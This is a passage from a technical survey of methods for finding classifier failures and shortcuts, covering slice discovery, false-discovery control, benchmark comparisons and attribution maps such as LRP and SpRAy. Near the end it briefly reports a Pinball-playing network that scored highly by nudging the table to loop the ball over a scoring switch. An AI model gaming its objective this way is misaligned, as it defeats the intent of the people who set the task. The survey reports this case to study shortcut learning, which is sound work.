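Here *e*ₛ is the error rate in the slice, *e* is the overall error rate, *n* is the number of examples and |*S*| is the size of the slice. The first term rewards a high error rate and the second penalises small slices. The whole dataset always scores 0.

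We can apply this to the tag-only knee model, which gets 50 of 1,000 images wrong, by treating the tag and the true label as attributes. Sagadeeva and Boehm used α = 0.95 in most of their experiments.

| Slice | Images | Errors | Error rate | Score at α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 0 |
| With tag | 500 | 25 | 5% | −0.05 |
| Healthy | 500 | 25 | 5% | −0.05 |
| Healthy with tag | 25 | 25 | 100% | 16.10 |

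Neither condition looks suspicious by itself, so a decision tree would gain nothing by splitting on either first and could easily miss the pair. The result also depends on the settings. At α = 0.5 the last slice scores −10, and SliceLine's default minimum size (32 examples or 1% of the data, whichever is larger) would exclude it at any α.

Adding a condition to a slice can raise its error rate, so SliceLine can't discard a slice just because its score is low. But adding a condition can never increase the number of images or errors. For each new combination, SliceLine takes the smallest image count and the smallest error count among the slices with one fewer condition, and calculates the highest score possible within those limits. If that score is no higher than 0, or no higher than the lowest score on the current list of top results, SliceLine discards the combination and every slice made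 by adding conditions to it.

With a minimum size of 20, the search keeps "healthy with tag". The slices above it have 25 errors each, so it could consist of 25 images that the model gets wrong. If 300 of the images were side views, with only 3 errors among them, the highest-scoring slice possible would have all 3 errors in 20 images. Its score would be 0.95 × (0.15/0.05 − 1) − 0.05 × (1,000/20 − 1) = −0.55, so the search could skip every combination that includes "side view".

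SliceLine's pruning never discards a top slice, so the search is guaranteed to find the best slices under its score, up to the number of conditions the user allows. On a table of 192 million rows, only 209 of about 75.6 million single-condition slices were large enough to keep, and the search reached six conditions in under 45 minutes on a cluster of computers. On some tables with many correlated columns, Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop at three or four conditions because even slices with many conditions stayed large.

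### Where images get their attributes

Unlike tables, images have no columns to search, but some image datasets include useful metadata. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) applies SliceLine to metadata such as gender and the degree of occlusion (how much of the subject is hidden). When a dataset lacks such metadata, the attributes have to be generated.

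Barlow, the method in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020), takes its attributes from a second neural network, trained to give the same answer despite small pixel changes meant to fool it. The features inside such a *robust* network are easier to visualise than those of an ordinary one. Barlow takes all the images with one true label, or one predicted label, and picks the 20 features that carry the most information about whether the audited model is wrong. It then fits a decision tree at most three levels deep to these features, and reports groups that have a clearly raised error rate and contain a sizeable share of the errors.

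A standard ImageNet classifier had an error rate of 30.9% on images labelled "purse". The rate rose to 41.8% among images where feature 1456 was below 0.3641, and this group contained 64% of the errors. The threshold defines the group precisely, but to describe it in words, a person has to look at the images in which the feature is strongest, heatmaps of where it responds, and images altered to amplify it. Here, they indicated that the feature responds to the buckle. In a study with 14 machine learning practitioners, 10 could describe the features in both of the classes they inspected. Some features were hard to describe because they mixed two concepts, such as sky and wires.

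Barlow depends on the robust network having a feature for whatever causes the errors, and it finds only correlations. For example, when the classifier predicted "Rhodesian Ridgeback" for an image without a dog collar, it was wrong more often (31.8% against 20.9%). The collar is a plausible shortcut, but Singla and colleagues leave it to people to judge whether a feature is spurious or, like the buckle, a proper part of the object that the model relies on too heavily.

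HiBug2 starts by asking a vision-language model, GPT, to name attributes of the main object, the background and the image as a whole. As part of this prompting, it shows GPT pairs of images from the dataset and asks what distinguishes them. GPT then lists the allowed values for each attribute and assigns one of them to every image. The search that follows drops slices only if they have fewer than 10 images, and it builds larger combinations only from the smaller ones that remain.

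Attributes that describe the background matter for finding shortcuts. Chen and colleagues note that the attributes in an earlier version, HiBug, mainly described the object itself. With the longer list, they found that BLIP, another vision-language model, tended to mistake black bears for sloth bears when the picture included something man-made, such as a zoo fence.

HiBug2 relies on GPT to identify and correctly record the attributes that matter. Chen and colleagues argue that a few tagging errors won't change a slice's average performance. That is reasonable for large slices, but two errors in a slice of 10 images could change the average a lot. Systematic mistakes would be worse, because a larger dataset wouldn't help if GPT regularly overlooked, say, small printed tags.

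*CB-SLICE* (2026) builds the attributes into the audited model. It works on a *concept bottleneck model*, which first predicts named concepts, such as "webbed feet", and then predicts the label from those concept predictions alone. The method uses only misclassified images and has three steps:

1. **Find the concepts behind the errors.** Set each concept to absent and then to present, and measure how far the predicted label probabilities move. Weight the two results by the probability the model gave to each setting, average over the errors in each class, and keep the top concepts.
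2. **Group the errors.** Fit a Gaussian mixture to the model's confidence in those concepts. Two extra terms favour groups that share the same true concepts and the same predicted ones.
3. **Name each group.** Change each concept again, this time measuring how much the change affects which group the image belongs to. The concepts with the largest effect become the group's keywords.

This is still clustering, but each coordinate is a named concept. The keywords also show whether the model got each concept right. In one Waterbirds slice, the model mistook land birds for water birds after wrongly predicting "medium size", a concept that belonged to water birds in about 94% of cases. When the model gets every concept in the keywords right but the label wrong, it has probably seen too few examples of that combination.

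The weighting in step 1 can give a low rank to a concept that the model gets confidently wrong. If the model is 99% sure that a concept is present, setting it to absent counts for only 1% of the score, even if the concept really is absent. The method also needs complete and accurate concept labels, and an ordinary network must first be rebuilt or extended as a concept bottleneck model.

### When the attribute is not on the list

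If nobody lists the tag as an attribute, the search can't include it in any combination. If tags are also spread evenly over views, ages and scanners, every listed slice of the 500 healthy knees has an error rate near 5%, and the search returns nothing useful.

The search can also mislead. Suppose scanner A produced 100 of the healthy images, including 20 of the 25 with tags. The search would correctly report a 20% error rate for "healthy, scanner A", and an engineer might spend weeks investigating that scanner's image quality. Clustering might group the tagged images before anyone has thought of tags, provided the embedding represents the tags.

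A concept bottleneck doesn't remove this problem either. The part of the network that predicts concepts still sees the whole image, so it could learn to predict "narrow joint space" from the tag, and the errors would then appear under that concept's name.

Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, make it easier to add an attribute. Their tool, SemSlicer, uses a language model to label a dataset by any criterion the user writes down, but someone still has to think of the criterion. HiBug2 can suggest failing combinations that the validation data don't contain, either by swapping a tag in a known bad slice for a similar one or by asking GPT. An image classifier's performance on the suggested slices was 7.6% lower with the first approach and 18.4% lower with the second. Both approaches only recombine attributes already on the list.

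### Slices that look bad by chance

A longer list of attributes is more likely to include the right one, but it also produces more false alarms. The usual test of a slice gives a *p-value*, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the slice were no worse than the rest. Testing at the 5% level means reporting every slice with a p-value below 0.05. If we test 200 slices and none has a real deficit, we should expect 200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms. For the 9,920 slices above, we should expect 496. Chung and colleagues point out that even with eight independent tests, there is a 34% chance of at least one false alarm.

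The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 200 slices would need a p-value below 0.00025. This makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it also misses many real failures. The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* instead limits the expected share of reported slices that are false. With *m* tests and a target of 5%:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the p-value at rank *k* with 0.05 × *k* / *m*.
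3. Find the largest *k* at which the p-value is no higher than this threshold, and report every slice up to that rank.

Here is an invented case with ten slices. The four not shown have p-values of 0.20 or more.

| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Below threshold? | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.010 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.020 | No | Yes |
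| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No | No |

The fourth slice misses its own threshold, but we report it because the fifth meets its threshold. Without correction, we would have reported six slices, and with Bonferroni only one.

The 5% guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. Slices in a lattice share many images, so the guarantee may not hold exactly. A stricter version that allows any dependence divides the thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10 ≈ 2.93, and would keep only the first slice here.

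Benjamini-Hochberg also needs all the p-values before it can report anything. Slice Finder tests slices one by one and may stop early, so Chung and colleagues use *α-investing*. The search starts with a small budget of allowed error, uses some of it on each test, and regains some whenever a test is significant. Their version risks the whole remaining budget on each test because they assume the real failures come early in the sorted list. If they don't, little may be left for later slices. *AutoSlicer* (2022) uses p-values to decide where to search next as well as which slices to report.

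SliceLine runs no significance test. Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that false discoveries are unlikely because the slices are large and a person inspects the few at the top. That seems too optimistic for slices near the minimum size. If a model has a 5% error rate, a slice of 32 images whose true error rate is also 5% has about a 2% chance of containing five or more errors, at least three times the average rate. Among 1,000 such slices, we'd expect about 20 to have that many errors by chance, and a search for the highest scores would tend to select them.

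HiBug2 doesn't use a statistical test either. It counts any slice of at least 10 images on which performance is at least 0.2 below the overall level. On photographs of five kinds of bear, it found 1,086 error slices for ResNet18 (a small standard network), 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP. The ResNet18 was 78% accurate on separate test images. A classifier with that accuracy has about a 5% chance of getting five or more of 10 randomly chosen images wrong. Five errors in 10 are enough for a slice to count, so some of the 1,086 slices are probably due to chance.

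Even the real error slices among the 1,086 aren't all separate problems, because many share tags. Chen and colleagues retrained the ResNet18 on 20 extra images of white, sitting teddy bears. Accuracy rose from 50% to 87.5% on that slice and from 84.0% to 86.2% on error slices that shared one of its tags. It fell from 82.9% to 79.1% on error slices that shared neither tag.

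## How often slice discovery finds failures that are really there

Tests of slice discovery methods differ in how much researchers know in advance about where a model fails. Researchers can know every failure if they create both the images and the model's mistakes. With real data, they may know only the failures they planted. With an ordinary model, they know none in advance and have to check each finding afterwards.

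### Planting every failure

Plumb and colleagues get complete knowledge in SpotCheck by generating the images themselves. Each image has a white or grey background, sometimes with noise, and may contain squares, rectangles, circles or text. The classifier has to tell whether an image contains a square. To plant a failure, they choose a combination of five to seven features, such as "orange striped squares with text on a noisy background", and mislabel every training image that has them all.

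They trained 100 models this way, each with one to three planted failures. The models were about 99% accurate on other images and almost always wrong on the planted ones, which rules out any other sizeable failure. To calculate a method's discovery rate and false discovery rate, Plumb and colleagues use two rules:

1. A returned slice *belongs* to a planted failure if at least 80% of its images come from that failure.
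2. The method *finds* a planted failure if the slices that belong to it together contain at least 80% of the failure's images.

A returned slice that doesn't belong to any planted failure is a false discovery. The second rule pools slices because a person can too. For example, someone shown "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" can conclude that the model fails on zebras.

Suppose a planted failure contains 100 images, and a method returns three slices that don't overlap.

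| Returned slice | Images | From the planted failure | Precision | Belongs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 45 | 90% | Yes |
| 2 | 60 | 15 | 25% | No |
| 3 | 50 | 40 | 80% | Yes |

Slices 1 and 3 contain 85 of the failure's 100 images, so the method has found the failure. The discovery rate is 1 and the false discovery rate is 1/3. If slice 3 had contained one fewer image from the failure, its precision would have been 78%, and only slice 1 would have belonged to the failure. Slice 1 contains 45 of the 100 images, so the discovery rate would have been 0.

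Plumb and colleagues tested four methods, each of which could return up to ten slices, and repeated the test on two collections of real photographs. On COCO, which contains everyday scenes with labelled objects, the models had to detect animals, vehicles or furniture, and the planted failures were groups such as "zebras" or "elephants with people". On OpenImages, the models had to tell birds from other animals, and each planted failure was one type of bird.

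| Method | Discovery rate, synthetic | False discovery rate, synthetic | Discovery rate, COCO | Discovery rate, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

The drop on photographs is larger than it looks because the scoring there was more lenient. Both thresholds fell from 80% to 50% on COCO, and a method had to cover only 30% of a failure on OpenImages. Even with the lower thresholds, the best method missed about half of the planted failures on COCO.

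The low false discovery rates are less reassuring than they seem. The SpotCheck models make almost no errors outside the planted failures, so a method has little else to group together. A real model also makes scattered mistakes, which a method can group into a slice by chance. The false discovery rate also leaves out any model on which the method found nothing. Nobody can calculate the rate on COCO, because a slice that matches no planted failure may still be a real failure that nobody planted.

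Plumb and colleagues also tuned each method on 20 extra synthetic models whose failures they knew, which a normal user wouldn't have. In this tuning, PlaneSpot's discovery rate was 0.57 when it ignored the classifier's confidence and 0.95 when it gave confidence a small weight. Spotlight's rate was 0.88 with a minimum size of 0.01, but 0.49 with 0.005 and 0.48 with 0.04. Barlow's decision tree found 7% of the failures at a depth of three levels, the limit in its original paper, and 48% at eleven.

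### More failures, and narrower ones

As the number of planted failures per model rose from one to three, every method found a smaller share of them and had a higher false discovery rate. Much of this happens because methods merge separate failures into one slice. If a slice contains equal numbers of images from two planted failures, its precision is 50% for each, so it is counted as belonging to neither, even though every image in it is a planted error.

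Plumb and colleagues checked which slices contained the images from the missed failures. For PlaneSpot, an average of 57% were in slices that merged several failures, and 42% were in slices with too many images from outside any failure. For Domino, these shares were 36% and 24%. Most of the rest were in slices that belonged to the right failure but covered too little of it. Spotlight was the only method that left a sizeable share of the images (13%) out of its slices.

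To check whether merging occurred because the embedding didn't separate the failures, Plumb and colleagues examined PlaneSpot's two-dimensional maps for the ten models where merging was worst. In eight of them, a person could easily see the planted failures as separate groups, so the merging happened in the clustering step.

Narrow failures are harder to find because they contain fewer images. Each SpotCheck feature has two equally likely values, so adding a feature to a failure's definition roughly halves the number of matching images. Out of 10,000 images, about 312 would match five features and about 78 would match seven. A small group has little influence on where a clustering algorithm puts its clusters, so a larger neighbouring cluster can easily absorb it. Every method except Spotlight found fewer of the narrower failures.

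The tests on photographs needed extra care because models don't always learn the failures that researchers try to plant. On COCO, 25 of 90 models didn't learn at least one planted failure, and models were less likely to learn narrow failures when several were planted. Plumb and colleagues therefore trained more sets of models, varying only the number of failures in some and only their narrowness in others. The methods generally performed worse as the number of failures rose, and this time all four did worse on narrow failures.

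Both effects make shortcuts harder to find. A strong shortcut leaves few exceptions, so its failure slices are small. In the knee example, the tag-only model has two, each containing 25 of the 1,000 images. Missing one failure can also make it harder to repair another. Plumb and colleagues cite earlier work in which techniques that fixed a single failure often made the model worse on others.

### What wrong labels do to a model

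Plumb and colleagues created failures by mislabeling every training image of a chosen kind, because this worked most reliably. Real failures rarely arise this way. On 50 further synthetic data sets, they flipped only some of the chosen images' labels. The intended failures appeared in 36 of the 50 models when half the labels were flipped, and in only 5 when 30% were. When they instead left the chosen images out of training, which is closer to how a rare group causes trouble in practice, the intended failures appeared in none of the 50.

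This probably makes the planted failures unusually easy to find. A model that has learned to answer "no square" for orange striped squares must be able to recognise them, so its embedding should separate them from other squares. Sohoni and colleagues also argue that a larger gap in accuracy makes two groups easier to separate in the classifier's own embedding. The gap is nearly 100 percentage points in SpotCheck, compared with 38 in the knee model that uses the tag only for unclear images.

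SpotCheck may also favour methods that use the classifier's own embedding, as PlaneSpot and Spotlight do. When Plumb and colleagues replaced Domino's CLIP embedding with the classifier's, Domino's discovery rate on SpotCheck rose from 0.64 to 0.80. They suggest instead that CLIP may represent drawings of shapes poorly because it learned mainly from photographs, which would also help explain why Domino beat Spotlight on COCO.

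### One known failure in real data

Eyuboglu and colleagues, who developed Domino, built a larger test from real data in which they typically know just one failure per model. They created each setting in four steps:

1. Choose a label to predict and a second attribute that defines the slice, using annotations that already exist.
2. Alter the data so that the model is likely to fail on the slice. They make the slice rare (1–10% of its class), correlate the attribute with the label (at a strength of 0.2 to 0.8), or give some of the slice wrong labels (1–30%).
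3. Train a network on the altered data.
4. Keep the setting only if the network is at least 10 percentage points less accurate on the slice than elsewhere.

This produced 1,235 settings, of which 984 use photographs, 221 use chest X-rays and 30 use recordings of brain activity. In 706 of them, the failure is caused by a correlation between an attribute and the label, and the slice consists of the examples where the two disagree.

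A discovery method forms its slices on one part of the data and then applies them to another. Eyuboglu and colleagues score each slice by precision-at-10, the fraction of its top ten examples that come from the planted failure. The method gets the score of its best-matching slice, and the planted failure counts as found if that score is above a chosen threshold.

By this standard, Domino found 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. The score is generous because it uses the known answer to pick the best slice, while a real user would have to recognise that slice among the others. It also ignores how much of the failure the slice covers. Plumb and colleagues point to a published Domino example in which the planted slice was "people wearing glasses" and the returned images all showed men wearing glasses. Those images would score perfectly, but a user might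 conclude that the model has a gender bias.

The test is also too strict in one way, because a trained network may have other failures besides the planted one, and a method that finds those instead gets no credit. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore also simulated classifiers by generating predictions directly. For photographs, the simulated classifier was right 40% of the time inside the slice and 75% outside it, with the outside errors spread at random. Discovery methods often scored higher on these simulations. The simulations had no competing failures, but they also usually had larger drops in accuracy, which make a slice easier to find.

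Eyuboglu and colleagues report in their summary that Domino's first suggestion was the exact name of the planted slice in 35% of settings. In their detailed scores, which cover only photographs and accept synonyms, Domino ranked the right name first for 34.7% of rare slices, 41.0% of correlation slices and 39.0% of slices with wrong labels. It put the right name in its top ten about half the time. This is impressive with thousands of phrases to choose from, but the planted slices come from existing annotations, so they tend to have ordinary names, and a shortcut that nobody has thought of may not have one.

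For shortcuts, the 36% matters less than the earlier finding that simply splitting examples by confusion matrix cell beat Domino's mixture model on photographs with planted correlations. This baseline also did well on correlation slices in the X-rays and brain recordings. Eyuboglu and colleagues conclude that when a correlation is strong, looking through the cells may be enough.

### Later comparisons

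Eyuboglu and colleagues also released a public benchmark, dcbench, with 886 settings of the same three types. In 2025, Yu and colleagues used it to test their manifold compactness method against three older ones. Their results for precision-at-10 were:

| Method | Correlation slices | Rare slices | Slices with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold compactness | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
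| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |

PlaneSpot came first in all three of Plumb and colleagues' tests but last in this one. The number of failures per model may partly explain the difference. On COCO, PlaneSpot did better than Domino when a model had several failures, but Domino did better when there was a single broad one, so settings with one planted failure suit Domino.

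The choice of test also seems to matter a lot. Domino, PlaneSpot and manifold compactness each came first in a comparison run by its own developers. Developers know how to get the best from their own method, and they tend to build or choose tests that focus on the problem it solves. The results may still be correct, but a ranking from one benchmark is weak evidence about which method will work best on a new model.

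The 2025 results show progress on planted failures, but they are weakest for shortcuts, since the new method scores lowest on correlation slices. Yu and colleagues also didn't compare the method with the confusion-matrix baseline.

*CB-SLICE*, the 2026 method for models that predict named concepts before making a final prediction, reports recovering known failures consistently better than leading methods. Here too, the method's own developers ran the test. It shows that the method can recover known biases in models built around a list of concepts, which is easier than finding an unlisted shortcut in an ordinary network.

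*CB-SLICE* also ranks its slices to help users ignore those that only reflect noise. Slices rank higher if the model gives their members the same wrong answer and if the members have similar concept predictions. But the method forms slices only from misclassified images, so every slice starts with 0% accuracy, and the ranking can't show whether the model also fails on other images that fit the same description.

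### Checking what people conclude from a slice

A slice is only useful if the person looking at it reaches a correct conclusion. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people do, using 15 computer science students who had some knowledge of machine learning. The researchers trained an object detector on COCO without planting any failures, then collected 60 slices covering airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Domino and PlaneSpot supplied 20 slices each. The other 20 were random samples of the model's errors, to imitate someone looking through mistakes without a tool.

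Each participant saw 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, they looked at 20 images and described a group on which they thought the model did badly. Three people saw each slice, which gave 180 hypotheses.

To check a hypothesis, Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to rank images of the object by how well they matched the description. They then went through the ranking by hand and selected up to 40 images that matched. They counted the hypothesis as correct if accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on typical images of the same object. They left out the 44 hypotheses for which they couldn't find 15 matching images.

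Of the remaining 136 hypotheses, 70 were correct (51%).

| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses | Standard error | Images that fitted the hypothesis, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 points | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 points | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 points | 12.9 |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. This is good evidence that a discovery method can help, but more than a quarter of the hypotheses from Domino's slices were still wrong. The two methods also ranked in the opposite order in Plumb and colleagues' overall result on COCO, which is another reason to be careful about applying results from planted failures to natural ones.

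Participants found slices from both methods easier to describe than random errors, but a slice that was easy to describe was no more likely to lead to a correct hypothesis. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted the description, 60% of the hypotheses from Domino and PlaneSpot were correct, compared with 61% overall. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the cause is the same as in the zebra example, where a slice leaves out the matching images that the model gets right.

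All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%. So even when a method has a good discovery score, a particular user may not name the failure correctly.

The study can't show how many failures everyone missed, because nobody knows the full list. It also couldn't check 44 hypotheses because they were too narrow, and narrow failures are the ones that methods struggle to find. By Johnson and colleagues' definition, the images used for checking come from the same pool that the methods searched. If those images included some from the original slice, the success rates would be somewhat too high.

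### Failures that nobody planted

One natural failure shows how a check can change the conclusion. Earlier researchers had found that an ImageNet classifier relied on people's hands to recognise a tench, a fish that anglers often hold up for photographs. This suggests that the model should fail on a tench without a person. Plumb and colleagues looked at a map of the tench images and suspected that this description was too broad. They collected 40 new photographs of each kind from Google Images:

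- Tench held by people: 40 of 40 correct.
- Tench in a net: 39 of 40 correct.
- Tench underwater: 35 of 40 correct.

The absence of a person doesn't seem to cause errors when the fish is in a net. The evidence that underwater photographs are harder is weaker. If we shuffled those five errors at random among the 80 underwater and hand-held photographs, all five would land in the underwater group about 3% of the time. Plumb and colleagues had already picked out this group from the map, so the result is suggestive. But the model's 88% accuracy on underwater photographs is far from the near-total failures in SpotCheck.

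Another case shows that a real failure need not come from a shortcut. A model trained on COCO did worse on cups when there was no dining table in the picture, which could mean that it relied on the table. But some of these pictures showed sports stadiums, where the cups were much smaller. Plumb and colleagues point out that after resizing, the cups might have had too few pixels for the model to recognise them.

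The pattern in chest X-rays is more suspicious. Yu and colleagues trained a network on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 X-rays, without planting any failure, and their method found the slice of side views described earlier. The network was right for 91.0% of all healthy patients but only 63.3% of those in the slice. The method also found a slice of ill patients, and the images sampled from it were all frontal views. The network was right for 31.5% of the patients in that slice, compared with 45.5% of ill patients overall.

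The frontal slice is some evidence that the model treats a side view as a sign of illness, because such a model would raise false alarms in side views and miss cases in frontal ones. If side views were just harder to classify, the model should miss more illness in those views. But the sample of images is small, and the method selected both slices for their errors, so this doesn't establish which explanation is right.

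## Attribution maps and the search for Clever Hans behaviour

Most of the methods so far start from a model's mistakes, so they can reveal little about a shortcut that agrees with the label in every available image. Attribution methods can examine correct predictions too. An *attribution map* scores each pixel by how much it contributed to one prediction, and people usually view it as a heatmap over the image. If a model correctly classifies a knee as arthritic but the heatmap highlights a printed tag, the viewer has reason to suspect that the tag is a shortcut.

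### Three ways to compute a map

Let *f*(*x*) be the model's score for a class, such as "arthritis", on an image *x* with pixels *x*ₚ. The simplest map, the *input gradient*, scores each pixel by the size of ∂*f*/∂*x*ₚ, the rate at which the class score changes as that pixel changes.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* that a gradient explains how the output would vary, not the output itself. In a network trained to play Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle, they found that the gradients were strongest around the ball rather than on it. The strongest gradients marked where the ball would have to be to change the network's output most.

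Gradients can also miss a feature that has already had its full effect. Suppose a tag raises the arthritis score by 2 per unit of brightness, but only up to a brightness of 0.5. For a tag with a brightness of 1, the gradient is 0, although removing the tag would lower the score by 1. *Integrated gradients* solve this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline image *x*′, often all black, to the real one:

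IGₚ = (*x*ₚ − *x*′ₚ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + *t*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ₚ d*t*

As the tag's brightness goes from 0 to 1, the gradient is 2 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 1, so the tag gets a score of 1. Over the whole image, the scores add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′). But a pixel that matches the baseline always gets 0, so black lettering gets 0 when the baseline is black.

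*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron *j* divides its share of the score, *R*ⱼ, among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions:

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) *R*ⱼ

In the simplest version, the contribution *z*ᵢⱼ is the activation of neuron *i* times the weight of its connection to *j*. Each neuron passes on exactly as much relevance as it receives, so the total is the same at every layer. Under this *conservation rule*, the relevance of all the pixels sums to the model's output, Σₚ *R*ₚ = *f*(*x*).

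Here is an invented network with three inputs and two hidden neurons, A and B. The output is A + 2B.

| Input | Value | Weight to A | Weight to B | Gradient | LRP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee joint | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Tag | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Empty corner | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

In the forward pass, A = 1×2 + 2×1 + 0×4 = 4 and B = 1×1 + 2×1 = 3, so the output is 4 + 2×3 = 10. In the backward pass, A and B get relevance scores of 4 and 6, the amounts they contributed to the output. The joint and the tag each supplied half of A's input, so each gets 2 of A's 4 points. The joint supplied a third of B's input and the tag two thirds, so they get 2 and 4 of B's 6 points. The totals are 4 for the joint and 6 for the tag, which add up to the output of 10.

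The gradient ranks the tag last, behind an empty corner that contributed nothing, because brightening the corner would raise the output quickly. Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline would give the same result as LRP here, but the two methods can differ in larger networks, where neurons switch on and off along the path from the baseline to the input.

Conservation only fixes the total, so a map that gave all 10 points to the empty corner would also satisfy it. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, therefore tested their maps by disturbing image regions in order from highest-scoring to lowest. The classifier's score fell faster than when they disturbed regions in random order. The version of LRP that did best on this test adds a constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by numbers near zero, so it does not conserve the total exactly.

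### The horse and the copyright tag

Bach and colleagues used LRP to compare two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs labelled for 20 kinds of object. They compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises many small patches of an image and applies a linear rule to the summary. The two had almost the same average precision on horses, 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier.

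In the network's map, the relevance was on the horse, while in the Fisher vector classifier's map, almost all of it was in the bottom left corner, where the photograph had a copyright tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues report that about a fifth of the horse pictures in this widely used benchmark had such a tag, and that nobody had noticed.

Cutting the tag out of horse pictures made the Fisher vector classifier's decision much weaker but left the network's virtually unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, which the Fisher vector classifier had correctly labelled as a car, changed that classifier's answer to "horse". This second test is more convincing because the picture contained no horse that could explain the answer.

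The two models also differed in how they recognised boats, despite similar average precision (70.88% for the Fisher vector classifier and 77.20% for the network). Bach and colleagues found that the Fisher vector classifier relied mostly on the water below the boat. To measure how much each model relied on the background, they divided the average relevance per pixel outside the box around the object by the average inside it. This ratio was generally higher for the Fisher vector classifier.

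### Spectral Relevance Analysis

Someone had to look through individual heatmaps to find the tag, and few people would do that for thousands of images. Lapuschkin and colleagues' *Spectral Relevance Analysis* (SpRAy) groups the maps first:

1. **Compute the maps.** Take the images of one class and make an LRP map for each.
2. **Shrink them.** Reduce all the maps to the same small size, which speeds up the later steps and leaves fewer numbers to compare.
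3. **Build a similarity graph.** Link each map to the maps most like it.
4. **Take the spectrum.** Compute the eigenvalues of *L* = *I* − *D*^(−½) *A* *D*^(−½), where *A* holds the strengths of the links and the diagonal matrix *D* holds each map's total link strength.
5. **Cluster.** Count the eigenvalues near 0 before the first large jump. This suggests the number of groups, and the matching eigenvectors give each map new coordinates for an ordinary clustering algorithm.
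6. **Inspect.** Look at the images and maps in each group, especially groups that stand apart from the rest.

The eigenvalues show how many groups there are because each completely separate part of a graph adds one eigenvalue of exactly 0. In an example with six maps, three highlight the joint and three highlight the tag. The maps in each trio have links of strength 1 to one another, and a single link of strength 0.1 connects the trios. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.03, 1.45, 1.50, 1.50 and 1.52, and the jump after the second one indicates two groups.

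For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy found four strategies for recognising horses. One group of maps highlighted a horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The remaining two highlighted the tag, one in portrait pictures and the other in landscape pictures. The tag probably forms two groups because SpRAy compares maps position by position, and the tag is in a different place in each format. A shortcut that moves around the image could therefore be scattered over many groups.

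SpRAy also found a shortcut in the deep network, which had seemed the more reliable of the two models. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the others at the edges. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it to recognise aeroplanes. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the shortcut.

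### Shortcuts without errors

When the tag and label agree in all 1,000 knee images, error clustering can't distinguish a model that uses only the tag from one that diagnoses perfectly from the bone, because neither makes any errors. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) may distinguish them because it uses the weights and activations inside the network. For arthritic knees, its maps should highlight the tag for the first model and the joint for the second.

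SpRAy adds little in the tag-only case, since all 500 maps of arthritic knees highlight the tag, so no group looks odd and a single map is just as revealing. Clustering helps more with the model that uses the tag only in the 40% of images that are unclear. About 200 of that model's maps should highlight the tag and 300 the joint, and a person who opened only a few might see nothing wrong.

Healthy knees are more difficult because the tag-only model recognises them by the missing tag. Under the basic LRP rule, a pixel with a value of 0 contributes nothing, so it gets no relevance. Lapuschkin and colleagues had the same problem with the black backgrounds of video games, so they used a different rule for the lowest layer.

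A network can also get a high score in a game by using a shortcut. One trained to play Pinball did better than humans, but its heatmaps never highlighted the flippers. It had learned to nudge the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch indefinitely. On a real machine, nudging the table this way would end the turn.

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) found in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* that a simpler alternative, searching a network's internal activations for outliers, doesn't work well for shortcuts. They put a small grey patch on 25% of the aeroplane images in a training set. An outlier detector picked out the marked images barely better than chance, because they still showed aeroplanes and so didn't stand out from the rest of their class. The detector worked perfectly when they instead put the patch on images of various objects and relabelled them all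 "aeroplane".

### Artefacts in ImageNet

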